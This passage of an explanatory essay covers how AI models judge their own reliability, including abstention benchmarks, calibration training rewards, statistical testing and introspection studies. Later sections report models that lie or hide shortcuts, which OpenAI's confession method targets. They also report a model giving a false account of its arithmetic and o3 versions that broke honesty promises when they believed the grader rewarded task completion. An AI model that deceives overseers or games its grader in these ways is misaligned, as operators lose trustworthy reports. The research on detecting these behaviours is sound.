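Sometimes the right response is to point out that information is missing. Suppose a user writes that a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give. Nobody can answer without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) assembles more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some leave out a key fact, some rest on a false premise, and others have no known answer.

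Models did almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but they almost never abstained on a medical set with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than small ones in the same family. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the ordinary models from which developers had made them. Giving one of the reasoning models more room to reason made it more accurate on answerable questions, but no better at abstaining and sometimes worse.

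Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training which rewards only correct final answers pushes models to give definite answers. The reasoning models often wrote doubts in their intermediate steps but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models carry internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but do not indicate this in their answers. This supports the more hopeful reading of Kalai's argument, that at least some information about likely failure exists in the model but is missing from the final answer.

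Instructions listing when to abstain helped both kinds of model and caused few needless refusals. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the fall in hallucination rates since then suggests that developers have reduced the problem. But the medical result is still a reason for caution in emergency work, where missing details are normal. If a model has no information about a child and assumes a typical weight, the dose it gives will look as well founded as any other.

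### Predicting success on a whole task

When operators give a model a job with many steps, such as planning a route around bad weather, they need to know before it starts, or at least partway through, whether it will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models can predict their own success on programming tasks, where software can check the result. Every model overestimated its success on 1,140 short tasks, though most did better than chance at predicting which ones they could do.

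In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline a series of nine contracts. Each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the researchers chose tasks so that a model would succeed at about half. The models saw the result of each contract they accepted. All of them kept predicting success more than half the time, but some, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to decline more contracts and earned more. They improved mainly by becoming more cautious, since they got only slightly better at picking which contracts to accept. Their choices were roughly sensible given their own estimates, which were too high.

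The third experiment used longer repairs to real software, with up to 70 actions per task. After each action, the model estimated its chance of completing the task. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve. The Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to complete than on tasks they went on to fail, but by the end it was high on both. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Operators should therefore not treat rising confidence during a long task as, by itself, a sign that the model will succeed.

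Newer work finds gaps at least as large.

| Model and task | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| A Gemini agent, judging its finished work | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, before attempting open mathematical problems | 62% | 10% |

The first row comes from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), which tested agents, models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. Asking an agent to look for bugs in its work, instead of asking whether the work was right, usually gave the best-calibrated estimates, though they were still too high. This method is easy to copy, but a second review takes time that an operator may not have.

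The second row comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* by Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026). They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained, and the model solved 9. Its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50% every time.

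The researchers' choice of problems probably exaggerates the gap. If a model's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, selecting only the problems with high estimates will pick out many overestimates. But that can hardly account for a gap of 51 percentage points, and operators would select cases in a similar way if they acted only on confident answers.

### Whether confidence marks the weak spots

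A person who can prove a theorem can nearly always count coffee mugs, but a model that can prove one may not be able to. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong and arranged them in groups of four close variants.

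*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly every time, the average fell to 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models tested, and additional reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. These visual errors matter for operators whose AI tools interpret camera images or X-rays.

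The exam scores answers but not confidence, so it doesn't show whether a model would flag the mugs it is about to miscount. Its results suggest that asking more than once would help, because the best models could solve every group at least some of the time. A model that miscounts on one try in four will sometimes give conflicting answers. If it miscounts only under one wording, repeating that wording will produce the same wrong answer, so designers should vary the wording between tries.

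*ConfidenceBench* gives some evidence about models' stated confidence on easy tasks. Its spatial puzzles include working out where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over on a table. A human volunteer got 92% of the spatial puzzles right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on them, while Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident. So some models account for their weakness on simple tasks when they state their confidence, at least when the question is in words.

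### Unfamiliar cases

The best evidence that a model's self-knowledge persists under distribution shift, its hardest test, comes from the same mathematical problems on which GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra looked so overconfident. No solutions existed for the model to memorize, yet its forecasts had an AUC of 0.714, meaning that a problem it solved had a higher forecast than one it failed about 71% of the time. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that the forecasts were informative.

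Kadavath and colleagues had found something similar in much weaker models, which were trained to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. The models could still do this to some extent for new kinds of question, but their predictions were less well calibrated.

The strongest evidence on the other side is that models can be wrong more often when they are more confident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could identify which piece of writing came from a teenager. Several treated an informal or polished style as a sign of the writer's age. For Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok, higher confidence went with more wrong answers. If a service accepted these models' high-confidence answers and sent the rest to a person for review, it would accept the less accurate ones.

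These results may differ because the models' mistakes had different sources. In the mathematical study, high forecasts often reflected a real feature of the problem that the model could use in a proof, even though it underestimated the remaining work. In the study of young writers, the same misleading cue could produce both the answer and the confidence in it. Patriot's classification of the Tornado had the second kind of fault. Before relying on a model's confidence, designers would need to test it on cases built to mislead, such as a friendly jet that descends like a missile, as well as on cases that are merely difficult.

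Where answers given with higher confidence are more often right, designers can use local results to correct confidence figures that are too high, as with the model for blocked coronary arteries. But the correction may fail when the vendor updates the model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* notes that updates can change both answer quality and calibration.

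Without such a correction, a supervisor in an ambulance control room can still use a ranking to choose which of 50 answers to review first. A missile crew with one contact on its screen has nothing to rank it against, so it needs to know whether "75%" means three times in four or, as with the mathematical problems, less than one in four.

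## Whether training can make self-assessment truthful and useful

Developers might be able to train a model not to state 75% confidence when it is right only a quarter of the time, but the usual training does not correct this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For reasoning tasks, the score is normally 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that also states its confidence gets the same score whether it writes 50% or 100%, so the score does not push the stated figure toward the model's actual accuracy.

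Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Training it on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The trained model's error was 37 percentage points, and its AUC was 0.50, meaning its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A model with the same accuracy would get the same figures by stating 100% every time. On six other kinds of task, training barely changed accuracy but raised calibration error from 40 points to 46.

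### Scoring a stated probability

A proper scoring rule scores stated probabilities so that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true belief. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and an answer given at 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

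The squaring matters. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the penalty is the plain gap, without squaring. Stating 60% would cost 0.48 on average and stating 100% would cost only 0.40, so exaggeration would pay. With the squared gap, stating 60% costs 0.24 and stating 100% costs 0.40. In general, if the true chance is p and the stated confidence is q, the average Brier penalty is

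p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The model can't change the first term on the right by stating a different number. The second term is zero only when q equals p.

If this rule is the only training reward, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which trained only for calibration, leave this loophole open.

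### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

The proposed remedy is a "Brier reward", which gives 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score. The table shows the reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
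| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average score is p² − (q − p)², where p is the true chance that the answer is right and q is the chance the model states. A model that states the true chance averages p², which is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, 0.16 for one with a 40% chance, and 0 for a deliberately wrong one. It therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

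Damani and colleagues prove that this holds for the Brier score and for other proper scoring rules whose penalties are bounded, given a large enough reward for being right. It fails for the logarithmic score, whose penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and so has no upper limit. With that penalty, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated at 60% confidence, would earn about −0.07 on average. A certainly wrong answer stated at 0% would earn 0, so a model could again earn more by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

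The proof applies to a model that earns the maximum possible reward, and real training may stop well short of that. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training and test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-paragraph questions | Right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 |
| Multi-paragraph questions | Brier reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 |
| Same models on six unfamiliar tasks | Right answers only | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
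| Same models on six unfamiliar tasks | Brier reward | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Right answers only | 72.9% | 26 points | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | Brier reward | 72.7% | 10 points | 0.67 |
| Same models on five unfamiliar tasks | Right answers only | 52.5% | 49 points | 0.52 |
| Same models on five unfamiliar tasks | Brier reward | 50.9% | 25 points | 0.60 |

On familiar tasks this is a large gain with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks the Brier reward roughly halves the error, but the figures an operator sees would still be off by more than 20 points on average. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers when asked the same question several times.

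Training a separate checker is a serious alternative to training a model to assess itself. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether the first one's answers were right. On mathematics, it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the model trained with the Brier reward (AUC of 0.78 against 0.67), but this advantage disappeared on unfamiliar tasks. Using a checker also requires running two large models.

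Response length also matters to an operator in a hurry. The trained model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, and its responses to the multi-paragraph questions averaged 249 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, the average fell to 113 tokens, but calibration error rose from 3 points to 9. The shorter response seems worth the added error when seconds count. Asking the conventionally trained model to write such an analysis reduced its error only from 37 points to 34, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

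### Getting models to use the whole scale

With the Brier reward, a model writes one confidence number per attempt and is scored only on that number. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores every number the model could have written. Before writing its confidence, the model computes a probability for each number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner calculates the Brier penalty for each number and averages the penalties, weighted by those probabilities. If an answer is wrong and the model was 70% likely to write "90" and 30% likely to write "50", the penalty is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25, or about 0.64, and training can adjust both probabilities at once. Li and colleagues prove that the penalty is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right.

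How well this training works depends on the model. Across five sets of questions, one of them familiar from training, ConfTuner cut the average calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B from 28 points to 11 and that of a Ministral model from 44 to 19. Qwen2.5-7B's error fell only from 38 to 29.

Models' existing habit of stating high confidence may explain some of these limits. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three newer models and found that fewer than 5% came with a stated confidence below 50%. Most wrong answers also came with high confidence. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model states, so a model that rarely writes "30%" rarely gets the higher score that "30%" would have earned.

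When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier reward, its calibration error fell but its AUC didn't improve. The few confidence scores it used most often moved closer to its average accuracy without getting better at distinguishing its mistakes from its correct answers. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

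The researchers fix this by adding a training stage before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers give each attempt a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and that attempt's result. If the model solved a problem 30 times out of 50, right attempts get a target of 80% and wrong ones get 30%. The model then learns from equal numbers of examples at each target, so it starts reinforcement learning already using the whole scale.

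With this preparation, the Brier reward gave a calibration error of 9 points on mathematics instead of 14, and 18 on unfamiliar tasks instead of 31. AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on unfamiliar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the preparation alone cut calibration error from 47 points to 25 but lowered AUC from 0.66 to 0.61, so the confidence figures were closer to the truth on average and worse at showing which answers to doubt.

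Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, attribute the problem to having the model write its confidence as a number. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. The model's confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the combined probability of both. This can give any value between 0 and 100%, and training can adjust it directly because the model doesn't have to pick a number at random.

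They also tried to improve a conventionally trained model's self-assessment without retraining, by averaging over all the digits it might have written. On mathematics this raised AUC from 0.78 to 0.86, but calibration error stayed near 20 points. So the model's probabilities contained information about its likely mistakes that was missing from the number it wrote.

To compare CREDO with the Brier reward, Fan and colleagues let each model answer only the 80% of cases on which it was most confident. On mathematics, answers were right 96.2% of the time with CREDO and 91.0% with the Brier reward. On programming, the figures were 68.6% and 60.8%. Some of the difference may come from better answers overall, because CREDO also uses the confidence figure to improve how the model learns to answer.

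Written confidence was also coarse in the same tests. On mathematics, the Brier reward gave designers only 15 distinct levels at which they could set a cutoff, while CREDO gave them 372. Operators don't need to see that many levels, but designers need a model whose confidence figures fall on both sides of the cutoff. If operators should act above 50%, for example, a model that writes only "90", "95" and "99" is no help, because every answer would pass.

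### Confidence in the reasoning, and lost accuracy

A model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, and the Brier reward then trains it to be confident. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model output two confidence scores, one for its reasoning and one for its answer. It adds a penalty for any gap between the two when the answer is right, and a penalty for confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

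On unfamiliar tasks, this gave Qwen3-8B a calibration error of 17 points, compared with 22 for the Brier reward, and an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.66. On familiar mathematics, it lowered calibration error by only one point.

As a side effect, the extra penalties reward a model for understating its confidence. If they counted as much as the Brier score, a model with a 60% chance of being right would get the highest reward by stating about 48%. RL-ARC's lower calibration error may therefore come partly from this bias offsetting the overconfidence of today's models. The same penalties could make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

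Lee and Lee's tests also show that better calibration can come with lower accuracy. On mathematics, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was right 59.5% of the time after conventional training, 52.1% with the Brier reward and 56.7% with RL-ARC. For Qwen3-8B, the Brier reward lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Damani and colleagues saw a larger drop when they first taught their model to analyze its uncertainty by imitating written examples. Calibration error on unfamiliar tasks fell to 18 points, the lowest of any method they tried on their mathematics-trained models, but accuracy on those tasks was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after conventional training. They suspect that the imitation stage made the model lose some of its earlier abilities.

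So the loss isn't inevitable, and it varies too much between models for a buyer to rely on a developer's claims about it. A doctor with time to check doubtful answers may still be better off with a model that makes more mistakes but flags them well, while a missile crew with no time to check would probably be better off with the more accurate model.

A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't retrain it. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method it could try that doesn't require retraining. The model answers 50 practice questions, states its confidence in each answer, and is scored with a logarithmic rule. At 99% confidence, a right answer earns 60 points and a wrong one loses 187. The full record of answers and scores then goes before every new question, along with an instruction to think step by step.

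Across four models and three sets of questions, average calibration error fell from 31 points to 13. Most of the reduction came from the step-by-step instruction, which lowered the error to 17 points without the practice record. For o3-mini, the most accurate model tested, the whole method reduced the error only from 10 points to 9, and AUC fell slightly. The method also adds reading and reasoning to every question, so an ambulance dispatcher would have to wait longer for each answer.

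### Training for what the reader will believe

All of these methods score the number the model outputs, but the operator acts on what they believe after reading the message, which may be quite different from that number.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) scored the reader's answers instead of the model's. Their model writes a paragraph on a topic. A reader who has seen only that paragraph then assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. The loophole in the logarithmic score doesn't arise here, because a paragraph that leads readers to a wrong answer gets a very low reward.

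In the first stage of training, the researchers sample many paragraphs on a topic from the original model and have another model merge them into a summary that turns agreement among the samples into stated confidence. If nine in ten samples give the same band, the summary gives that band about 90%. The original model then learns to write such summaries directly. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which software simulates the reader because paying people to read every paragraph would cost too much.

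Human readers also made significantly better calibrated forecasts on trivia questions when they read these paragraphs than when they read those of a model trained only to be factually correct, and their forecasts were about as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement extended to science and biomedical questions.

When the model wrote short biographies, a task it hadn't trained for, more of its claims were true, but Band and colleagues attributed some of this to vaguer claims. "He worked in motor racing" is more likely to be true than a claim that names the team and the year. A vague statement can be well calibrated and still be useless to a crew that needs to know whether a contact is a missile.

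Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models against a listener who accepts or rejects each answer. The listener was another language model, which they told to ignore its own knowledge. They also blanked out the answer, so that it had to judge by how confident the text sounded. Training favored responses in this order:

1. A right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong one that it rejects.
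2. A right answer that the listener rejects.
3. A wrong answer that the listener accepts.

Five people then accepted or rejected the model's answers to trivia questions, excluding any question whose answer they already knew. Before the model was trained, they accepted 31 right answers and 32 wrong ones. Afterward, they accepted 30 right and 17 wrong. The test was small and covered only trivia, but a designer would hope for this result, since people rejected many more wrong answers and hardly any more right ones.

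### Refusals, and confidence that pleases the listener

LACIE made some models refuse far more often. The base version of Mistral-7B declined 0.8% of trivia questions before training and 25% after, even though none of the training examples contained a refusal. The refusals were well placed, since the model had done much worse than usual on those questions before training. But at that rate, an emergency department would get back a quarter of its cases, and its staff might do no better on them than the model would have.

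Calibration doesn't seem to require heavy refusal in general. The base version of Llama3-70B went from declining 13% of questions to 33%, but a version already trained for conversation only went from 2% to 5%. The Brier reward doesn't encourage refusal, since even an answer with a 5% chance of being right earns slightly more than nothing on average when the model states 5%. Designers can then choose a confidence cutoff below which answers are hidden from the operator, and change it later without retraining the model.

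A harder objection is that a model trained on listeners may learn to sound convincing. LACIE treats convincing a listener of a wrong answer as the worst outcome, but it also teaches the model to put on a show of certainty when its answer is probably right. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model stated 100% confidence and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this annoying. In an emergency, the larger danger is that the model will use the same tone when it is confidently wrong, and a junior doctor may find it hard to argue with.

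Another problem is that a model trained with software as its listener learns which phrases work on that software, and hurried people may read the same phrases differently. Band and colleagues limited this risk by penalizing the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Both teams checked their results on people, but none of those people were under time pressure.

### A reward based on the operator's decision

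LACIE always treats accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a right one, which suits a trivia game. For a dispatcher, ignoring a real cardiac arrest may be much worse than sending an ambulance nobody needed. A reward for emergency work could weight each error by the harm it would do in the operator's actual setting, and those weights would determine the decision threshold.

Suppose an operator acts whenever the stated confidence q is above a threshold t. Scale the stakes so that acting on a right answer gains 1 − t and acting on a wrong one loses t. If the true chance is p, acting is worth p − t on average. For operators whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average result is

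pq − q²/2 = ½[p² − (q − p)²].

This is exactly half the average Brier reward, so Damani and colleagues' method can be read as training a model for an operator whose stakes could be anything.

Real operators are more predictable. If doctors' thresholds for giving antibiotics range from 5% to 50%, designers could draw a threshold from that range for each training case, hide it from the model, and reward the model according to the result of the decision. Training would then focus on accuracy between 5% and 50%. But the model could write 95% when the truth was 60% without losing any reward, because the doctor would treat either way. Designers should therefore avoid showing exact figures above 50%, in case someone uses them for another decision.

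They could also penalize reading time. In the sepsis example, treating a patient with a 60% chance of sepsis gains 5 units on average. If each second of delay subtracts 0.1 units, a two-second message leaves 4.8 and a twenty-second explanation leaves 3. The model would learn to give the longer explanation only when it improved the decision by more than the 1.8 units lost to the extra reading time.

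Nobody seems to have trained a model on both an operator's threshold and the demands on the operator's time. Band and colleagues considered rewarding a model based on real decisions but chose forecasts instead, because it is hard to trace the result of someone's decision back to the text they read. Mohamadi, Wang and Li's *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) comes close on the threshold by training models on logic puzzles with the kind of adjustable penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks.

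Software can simulate a reader who believes what it reads, but time pressure is harder to simulate. Simulating a dispatcher with ten seconds left would require data on how people read in that situation, and there is very little.

Work on lists of answers shows why the reward should account for the operator's time. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the Brier reward to models that give several answers, each with its own confidence, such as tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. On a set of medical cases where several diagnoses could be plausible, a list of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 from asking a single-answer model three times. But the first diagnosis was correct only 43% of the time, down from 55%. A doctor who can read all three and order tests is better off with the list, but one who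 reads only the first diagnosis is worse off.

### Tasks without an answer key

Every method so far requires knowing which answers were right. The researchers used trivia, mathematics, programming and exam questions, where software can check the answer. Even the "unfamiliar" tasks had answer keys, so the tests show that calibration can partly carry over to new subjects, but they provide little evidence about judgments such as whether an approaching pilot is hostile.

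In some emergency work, the correct answer eventually becomes known. The Copenhagen service learns which calls involved cardiac arrest, and hospitals find out which patients had sepsis. A developer could train a model on these records, though they take time to collect and may contain mistakes. If a doctor gave antibiotics early and the patient recovered, the record may never show whether the patient had sepsis. Air defense has far fewer real cases, and training on simulated ones teaches a model how often it is right in the simulator, which may differ from how often it is right in real use.

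Most of these experiments also used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. The arithmetic of a proper scoring rule applies to a model of any size, but developers would have to measure how much accuracy or calibration a larger model would gain or lose.

### Honest reports about the model's own conduct

In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to train models to report their own failures honestly. After GPT-5 Thinking answers, a user can request a "confession", a separate report on whether the model followed its instructions and where it fell short. During training, the confession earns reward only for honesty and does not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model loses no reward by admitting that it took a forbidden shortcut.

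OpenAI tested the method in situations meant to bring out invented facts, ignored instructions, scheming, and tricks for earning reward without doing the task. When the model lied or left out its shortcomings in its main answer, it often admitted this in its confession. Training made confessions only modestly more honest.

Such a report could tell an operator things that a confidence figure can't. Suppose a doctor asks for a dose and tells the model to check for interactions with the patient's other drugs. If the model skipped the check, the report might reveal this, but a confidence figure of 90% wouldn't. The doctor could then do the check in a few seconds.

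However, a confession comes after the answer, and someone has to read it. In an emergency, it would be more practical for software to read it and show a short notice such as "Drug interactions not checked". A confession also can't report a mistake that the model has no sign of having made, such as a wrong answer given in good faith. Because a grader has to judge whether each confession is honest, the model can also learn to please the grader instead of confessing honestly.

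## How a system's account of its limits can be checked

A hospital that buys a model trained to assess itself must decide whether to believe its assessments. The vendor may claim that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, that its report reflects what it computes internally, or that operators decide better because of the report. Each claim needs its own test, because each can be true without the others. An aid that states 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated if 80% of its answers are right, even if it never assesses an individual case. A model can report its internal state accurately and still mislead if the same false cue produced both its answer and its confidence. The students who chose between uncrewed vehicles had accurate confidence labels but made no better decisions.

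### Comparing stated confidence with results

Testers usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They group a system's answers by stated confidence and plot one point per group, with confidence along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side. Points fall on the diagonal if the system is perfectly calibrated and below it if the system is overconfident. The diagram is unreliable when groups are small, because chance can move a point well off the diagonal. A system that is right exactly 90% of the time in the long run when it states 90% confidence has about a 96% chance of getting between 16 and 20 right out of 20 such answers.

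Suppose a test of 1,000 answers gives these invented results.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Errors expected | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 124 | 80 | 76 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 60 | 60 |
| 99% | 500 | 480 | 5 | 20 |

Answers given at 99% confidence are wrong four times as often as they should be, even though the average gap between confidence and accuracy is only 1.9 percentage points and the 99% point sits just below the line on the diagram. These errors are the most likely to do harm, because an operator who might double-check an answer given at 60% will act at once on one given at 99%.

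The 20 errors may also have something in common. If they all came from 25 friendly jets descending toward their base, the system was right about only a fifth of those jets while stating 99% confidence. Testers should draw a separate diagram for each condition operators will face, and count high-confidence errors directly, because a small gap on a diagram can hide them.

### How many trials a claim needs

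Suppose a vendor claims that an aid makes at most one error in 1,000 in the answers operators will act on without checking. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of no errors in n trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 trials and about 5% for 3,000. So 3,000 trials without an error support the claim at 95% confidence, meaning that a system with a higher error rate would fail such a test at least 95% of the time.

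A system that makes an average of three errors per 1,000 trials would still complete 1,000 trials without an error one time in 20. As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free trials needed to support a claimed error rate is 3 divided by that rate. A claim of one error per 1,000 trials therefore requires 3,000 error-free trials, or about 4,700 trials if one error occurs during the test.

Few emergency services can collect 3,000 real cases. Copenhagen, with 200 cardiac arrests every three months, would need almost four years. Patriot fired on eleven targets in Iraq, and even if it had been right every time, its true error rate could have been as high as 24%. A simulator can supply more cases, but 3,000 runs of the same 30 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, since a system that fails a scenario once will probably fail it again.

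The calculation also assumes that every trial has the same chance of error, which may not hold when conditions change. Suppose an aid handles 3,000 calls without error, but only 150 of them are in a language other than Danish. For those callers, the test supports a claim of at most one error in 50. If such calls become more common, the overall figure no longer applies. The guarantee behind conformal prediction also fails when conditions change in this way.

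A software update also restarts the count, because the 3,000 trials tested the old version. Testers can run stored cases through the new version in an afternoon, but the results are valid only if the developer did not train it on those cases.

### Internal signs of knowing and not knowing

A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy overall even if it has little to do with the particular answer. For example, a model might have learned to state 60% confidence on every question about drug doses because those questions are hard. A report based on internal signs of whether the model has learned the specific dose would be more useful, and might hold up better on unfamiliar cases.

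Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found such signs in small open models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many individual signals, to look for signals that responded almost exclusively to known entities or to unknown ones. One signal responded to real names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

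Changing these signals changed what the model did. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" signal in the smaller model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they removed that signal, it refused much less often. Strengthening the "known" signal made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in larger models.

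The signals had less influence on the model's reports about itself. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, the model's answer leaned toward "yes", and strengthening the signals shifted that answer only slightly. They also found an uncertainty signal, present before the model began its answer, that predicted mistakes with an AUC of 0.73, so an alarm based on it would miss many errors or go off too often. Ferrando and colleagues caution that these signals may be specific to recalling facts, so they may not exist for a task such as interpreting a radar track.

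In March 2025, Anthropic researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined to answer by default, but recognizing a name suppressed the refusal. This helps explain some invented answers, because a name can be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model has learned little else about the person. A drug name could have the same effect when the model hasn't learned the dose for a child.

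In the same work, researchers found that the model gave a false account of its own reasoning. It correctly added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

### Testing a model's reports about itself

Conversation alone cannot show whether a system's report about itself is accurate, since a made-up account can sound just as convincing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic addressed this by adding the internal pattern for a known concept, such as "all caps", to a model's activity and testing whether the model could detect it. The model had been told that this might happen, and on control trials nothing was added.

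According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected a planted concept in about 20% of trials, and weaker models did much worse. Lindsey warns that even when a model correctly names the concept, the rest of its description could be made up.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues, later found the same ability in models that anyone can download. Of the 500 concepts tested, models detected 242 at least 32% of the time. Macar reports no false alarms and says the ability was absent before the models' final stages of training.

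A system that raises few false alarms but misses most faults gives an operator useful warnings, though the lack of a warning is only weak evidence that there is no fault. Suppose 10% of cases have a fault, and the system reports a fifth of those faults and never raises a false alarm. When it gives no warning, the chance of a fault is still about 8%.

Sometimes a model contains relevant information that its answer leaves out. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's answers normally reported no planted concept, although its middle layers contained clear signs of detection that faded toward the output. When the researchers first gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported detecting 39.9% of the planted concepts, up from 0.3%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6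 percentage points. A vendor could therefore change how often a model reports a problem by rewording its instructions, so testers should use the exact instructions that operators' systems will have.

These experiments all test whether a model detects a pattern that someone planted. Detecting that its own answer is wrong may require a different ability. Software could read the model's internal signals and flag answers where those signals conflict with the stated confidence, but a hospital buying a commercial model will rarely have the access this requires.

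### Misreporting under reward

A model may also misreport its limits because training favored something other than the truth. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models that try to satisfy the grader, the process that scores their answers in training. These models are hard to recognize because they behave exactly like honest ones whenever the grader rewards honesty.

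The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

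| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

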